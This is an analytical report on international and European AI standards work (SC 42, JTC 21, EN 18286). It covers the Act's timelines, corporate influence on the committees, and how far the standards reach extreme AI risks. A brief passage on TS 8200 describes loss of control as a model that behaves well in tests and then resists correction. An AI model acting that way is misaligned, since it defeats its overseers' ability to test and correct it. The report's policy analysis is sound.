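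These arguments are strongest for subjects such as terminology and logging, where Europe has worked largely from international texts. They are weaker for Article 17, because SC 42 would have had to write duties from EU law into an international standard and win the votes of countries that have no such law.

JTC 21 could perhaps have written a shorter European supplement to ISO/IEC 42001. The JRC had suggested that the new standard refer to the relevant clauses where appropriate. Instead, the draft has no normative references, meaning that its requirements include no other document. The annex helps a certified company see what it has already done, but the company still has to check its system against all of EN 18286.

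### Missed deadlines and a new timetable

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. A revised request followed in June 2025, with a new deadline of August 2026, according to JTC 21's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). In the slides, JTC 21 attributes the delay to the technical complexity, the time needed for consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down. Such delays are common in the EU, where the revision of the cement standard has taken more than a decade.

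In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on two measures to speed up work on the standards, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

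There are good reasons to object to these measures. When a draft skips the formal vote, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version. If the Commission cited the text, providers could therefore follow it for years even though a national body had identified a serious flaw. A small drafting group also gives its members more influence over the wording than they would have in a full working group. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups can still comment on each draft, that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary.

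EN 18286 does not seem to have needed the shortcut. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and iTeh Standards' record shows a formal approval vote closing on 11 June. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July as the first supporting the Act. JTC 21 approved the project in autumn 2024, so drafting and approval took less than two years.

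By then the EU had postponed the deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk obligations were due to apply. Systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, now have to comply by 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate must comply by 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

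The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, confirms that one harmonised standard on quality management came out that month but doesn't give its number. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, identifies it as EN 18286:2026 and dates the citation to 14 October, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

According to the Parliament's timeline, standards for the other nine subjects in the request were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider can now gain a presumption that its quality management system meets Article 17, but not that its AI system is accurate or robust. If the missing standards are not ready when the obligations apply, providers will have to show compliance by other means. The Commission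 could also adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it sets itself.

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Other routes to legal force

SC 42's standards can also carry legal weight outside the EU's system. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The JRC's criticisms of SC 42's texts would help the EU argue that this exception applies. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among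 other things, how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not make them adopt any particular one. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, went further and named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the benchmarks for judging whether an organisation's risk management was reasonable. Legislators postponed that law in 2025, before it took effect, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

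## How do AI safety advocates judge SC 42's work?

Few people who worry about severe harm from AI have published a judgement of SC 42 itself. Most write about JTC 21 or standards in general, and some show their opinion by helping to write standards. Those who take part see an existing institution with worldwide reach, while critics object that the standards are voluntary, written largely by companies, and hardly cover the most dangerous systems.

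### The case for taking part

When SC 42 was a year old, Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) urged AI researchers to help write international standards. Countries that compete for AI companies may be tempted to loosen their rules, and Cihon thought shared standards would leave them less room to do so. Standards could also build trust, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard tells its rivals something about how it works without publishing its research. States can then build on shared definitions and measurements, as they did when a framework convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

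Cihon preferred SC 42 to the IEEE, an engineers' association whose AI standards were further along at the time. Governments had written ISO standards into their regulations, but Cihon found no such mandates for IEEE standards.

Cihon did not assume that companies would adopt every useful standard. If a standard makes products work together, each company gains by following it. But as with pollution limits, a company can save money by ignoring safety standards while others comply, so someone has to enforce them. Cihon expected the most difficulty with safety in basic research, which is far from anything a customer buys. ISO 14001, on environmental management, shows that such a standard can be widely adopted without solving the larger environmental problems. In 2017, companies held more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, and certification could cost over $100,000 per site.

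Cihon recommended that AI companies learn how standards bodies work, that researchers join national committees and SC 42's working groups, and that organisations such as the Partnership on AI become liaisons. They could also develop standards elsewhere and submit them to JTC 1 later, through a procedure that had already produced over a hundred standards. Cihon suggested two new standards: a safety checklist for researchers to complete before starting a project, and a uniform way to measure AI capabilities.

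In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee for SC 42, and the British committee had none. Many have since joined. By January 2025, the British AI committee included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Partnership on AI is now a liaison.

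Progress on the standards themselves has been slower. SC 42 has a draft framework for characterising the methods and capabilities of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42102, which is probably the closest it has come to Cihon's second proposal. It has nothing resembling the checklist for research. Cihon thought the most valuable project to join was probably a report on the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 has published it, but only as a technical report, which sets no requirements.

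### What safety organisations say and do

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has followed Cihon's advice to join the committees. Its standardisation lead, James Gealy, edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, SC 42's planned specification on testing generative AI, and co-leads JTC 21's standard on risk management, according to AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy*. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* adds that he leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. SaferAI evidently thinks standards are worth improving, but that doesn't mean it approves of the existing ones.

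The AI Standards Lab prepares material that committees can use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues sources of risk in general-purpose AI and measures against them. On a poster about the catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as damage or loss to people, property and the environment, which avoids the problem with ISO 31000's definition of risk.

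Academic researchers have mostly judged AI standards as a group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (October 2025) compared risk management standards with frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for handling critical risks from their most capable models. The standards have well-tested terms and practices, which the companies' frameworks lack. But the AI standards date from before general-purpose AI and are updated less often than the frameworks. SC 42 had largely finished ISO/IEC 23894, for example, before ChatGPT came out.

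Some calls for standards are too vague to help a committee. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that people agree that standards for frontier AI are important, but that it is often unclear what type they want. Under the Asilomar principles of 2017, which the Future of Life Institute publishes, developers should avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". Here "standards" seems to mean careful practice in general, which gives SC 42 no guidance on what to write.

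### Process without a limit on danger

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own risk criteria, so in principle a developer could obtain a certificate even if its model gave useful help to someone building a biological weapon. It would have to assess that risk and the model's effects on society, but the standard sets no level of danger at which the developer must stop.

Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the example of a company that takes every prescribed step against bias in its data and still has a system that discriminates.

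The best reply is that international standards do set limits where engineers can measure the danger. IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic control systems, defines four levels of reliability. At the highest, a safety function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which engineers can estimate from the failure rates of components. No one has comparable data on how often a new AI model will help an attacker. Cihon accepted that a standard for measuring capabilities would have to wait for basic research.

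A regulator can also push standards bodies to be more specific. The European Commission reviews draft harmonised standards with a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on the competence or resources of the company that makes it. No regulator plays this role for SC 42. The objection is therefore correct about ISO/IEC 42001, but SC 42 would have needed an agreed way to measure dangerous capabilities before it could set a limit on them.

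### Three years for a standard, months for a model

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told an audience of standards officials that "our typical standards development cycle is not fit for purpose for what AI ..." according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. SC 42's record supports him. Its amendment on generative AI terms has already taken more than three years, and in its 2025 business plan the committee projected that a specification for testing systems that keep learning after release was five or more years away. Cihon's 2019 description of international standards as an agile tool of governance now looks optimistic.

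The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, defends the pace. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that the process takes the time needed to gather contributions from a broad range of people. In June 2026, ISO and IEC updated their guidance on how committees can use AI to work more efficiently, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). But AI can only speed up the drafting. The ballots and comment periods for a full standard that goes through every stage take 38 to 46 weeks in total.

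The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an example of a faster process. In September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, and it was ready in July 2025, about two months late. There were still arguments about influence. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups were complaining to the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at the consultancies that supported the drafting.

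A more convincing defence of SC 42 is that some parts of a standard last longer than others. A rule that someone other than the developer must test a model would still suit next year's models, but a particular set of test questions may be useless within months. A committee can write the rule and leave the test questions to others. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks and contributes to ISO's work, favours standards that refer to open benchmarks developed by the community. This would work only if someone kept the benchmarks up to date.

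Writing standards earlier would also help, and Singapore wants to do so. Choy Sauw Kook, a senior official there, said in April 2026 that standards "can no longer follow mature markets", according to MLex. But a committee that writes standards early could choose a poor method before anyone knows which ones work. SC 42 has chosen technical specifications for its projects on red teaming and generative AI, which is a sensible compromise because a technical specification doesn't rule out competing methods.

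### Who writes the standards and who can read them

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
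| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM, and another four worked for Huawei.

The count missed many members, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory also could not confirm every claim of membership. The group saw no reason to expect a bias, but company employees may be more likely than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn.

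A survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025 had a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in the first and as an independent in the second. Outsiders cannot check this because the detailed results are on an internal platform.

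A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager.

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked how many members represented industry and other interests, and for a list of their names and affiliations. The Commission replied that it had no data on affiliations beyond the survey. It opposed conflict-of-interest rules like those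 for its own expert groups, arguing that they would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request, like the count, concerns the European committee, and she has no authority over ISO or IEC.

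There is no comparable count for SC 42. The latest breakdown of participants that Corporate Europe Observatory could find was a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%. Its evidence on SC 42 itself is partial. The chair works for Huawei's research arm, and the convenors include employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. Corporate Europe Observatory also identified the editors of seven international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of those editors were from companies.

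The membership of national committees may be a better guide, because these committees decide how countries vote. Over half of the British AI committee's 89 members came from industry, and only two came from civil society. Cihon had identified this committee as Britain's route into SC 42.

An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard for the AI Act. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. The expert was more critical of SC 42, saying that nobody there had challenged the definition of risk until it became an issue in Europe. The expert also said that many international AI standards contain only recommendations because of industry lobbying.

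Companies have knowledge that a committee needs, and they are the main users of its standards, so the more useful remedy is to help other groups take part. The EU gives the trade unions' confederation, ETUC, an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and the consumer association ANEC €1.37 million. But a group that also wants to follow SC 42 needs roughly twice the staff time.

The price of standards also makes outside scrutiny harder. A company can easily afford ISO/IEC 42001, but a volunteer who wants to compare a dozen standards may not be able to pay for them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission interprets this as covering only standards it has cited in the Official Journal, which excludes drafts and nearly all of SC 42's work. Sales help fund the standards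 bodies, so free access would require other funding.

### Extreme risks in the catalogue

Judging by their titles, several SC 42 documents deal with dangerous AI. The table shows each document's stage of development as listed in ISO's June 2026 catalogue.

| Document | Subject | Requirements? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Some | Published |
| 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | None in part 1; parts 2 and 3 describe methods | Parts 1 and 2 published, vote on part 3 closed |
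| TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | None | Published |
| TS 22440 series | AI and functional safety | Yes, in part 1 | Committee drafts |
| 42105 | Human oversight | Guidance | Final draft |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Too early to tell | Newly registered |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing of text-based generative AI | Too early to tell | Newly registered |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Guidance | Committee draft |
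| 25870 | Data for incident reports | Too early to tell | Newly registered |

SC 42's published documents mostly address older concerns. TS 8200 describes how a person or another system can take control of an AI system, including the resources a handover requires and what can go wrong. This is useful for a self-driving vehicle, but less so for a model that behaves well in tests and resists correction later, which is what many safety researchers mean by loss of control.

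Robustness is a different property from safety. Part 2 of the 24029 series explains how to prove mathematically that, for example, small changes to an image will not alter how a network classifies it. That is valuable in software that reads medical scans, but a robust model can still be dangerous if it reliably gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent.

The TS 22440 series will probably contain the firmest requirements on the list. It covers AI in safety functions, such as a system that stops a machine when someone comes too close. SC 42 planned a joint ballot with JTC 21 and IEC's functional safety committee, and may later turn the series into a full standard. Few of the worst scenarios for frontier models involve such safety functions.

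The unfinished projects are more relevant. One of them, TS 42119-8, covers benchmarking and red teaming, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore. In red teaming, testers try to make a system behave dangerously, and developers already test frontier models this way. But the standard's title in the catalogue limits it to systems that take in and produce text, so an AI agent that sends emails or runs code may fall partly outside it.

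Extreme risks do appear in an early ISO draft that seems to be TS 25568. One of its objectives is that AI-generated knowledge should pose no catastrophic threat to people, society or the environment. Another is to avoid society-wide deception and incitement. But according to the table of contents, all eight specific objectives, including privacy and fairness, fit on a single page. The ISO proposal for what appears to be the same document describes guidance on analysing and treating risks, so even a longer version would not require developers to do anything.

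The EU's code of practice goes much further. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories agree to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and do not go ahead with a model whose risks exceed those levels. They also test their models, normally with outside evaluators, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. They have two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. Judging by its title, ISO/IEC 25870 will standardise what goes into an incident report but not require anyone to send one.

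The code also has weaknesses. It is voluntary, and it lets developers choose their own acceptable levels of risk, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The AI Act's obligations for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, as ETUC noted, but developers may show that they meet them without using the code.

SC 42 can fairly reply that it writes standards for every organisation that develops or uses AI, and that very few of them train frontier models. Regulators can deal with those few directly, as the EU does. SC 42 has also begun to address the advocates' concerns. Its 2025 business plan lists incident reporting, generative AI risks and a series on testing among the past year's new work areas.

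SC 42's most useful contribution would probably be a common test method. The code asks developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities but leaves many of the details to them, so two companies can test for the same danger and get results that aren't comparable. A good red-teaming specification could make them comparable, including for regulators outside Europe. In June 2026, SC 42 had only just registered the project.
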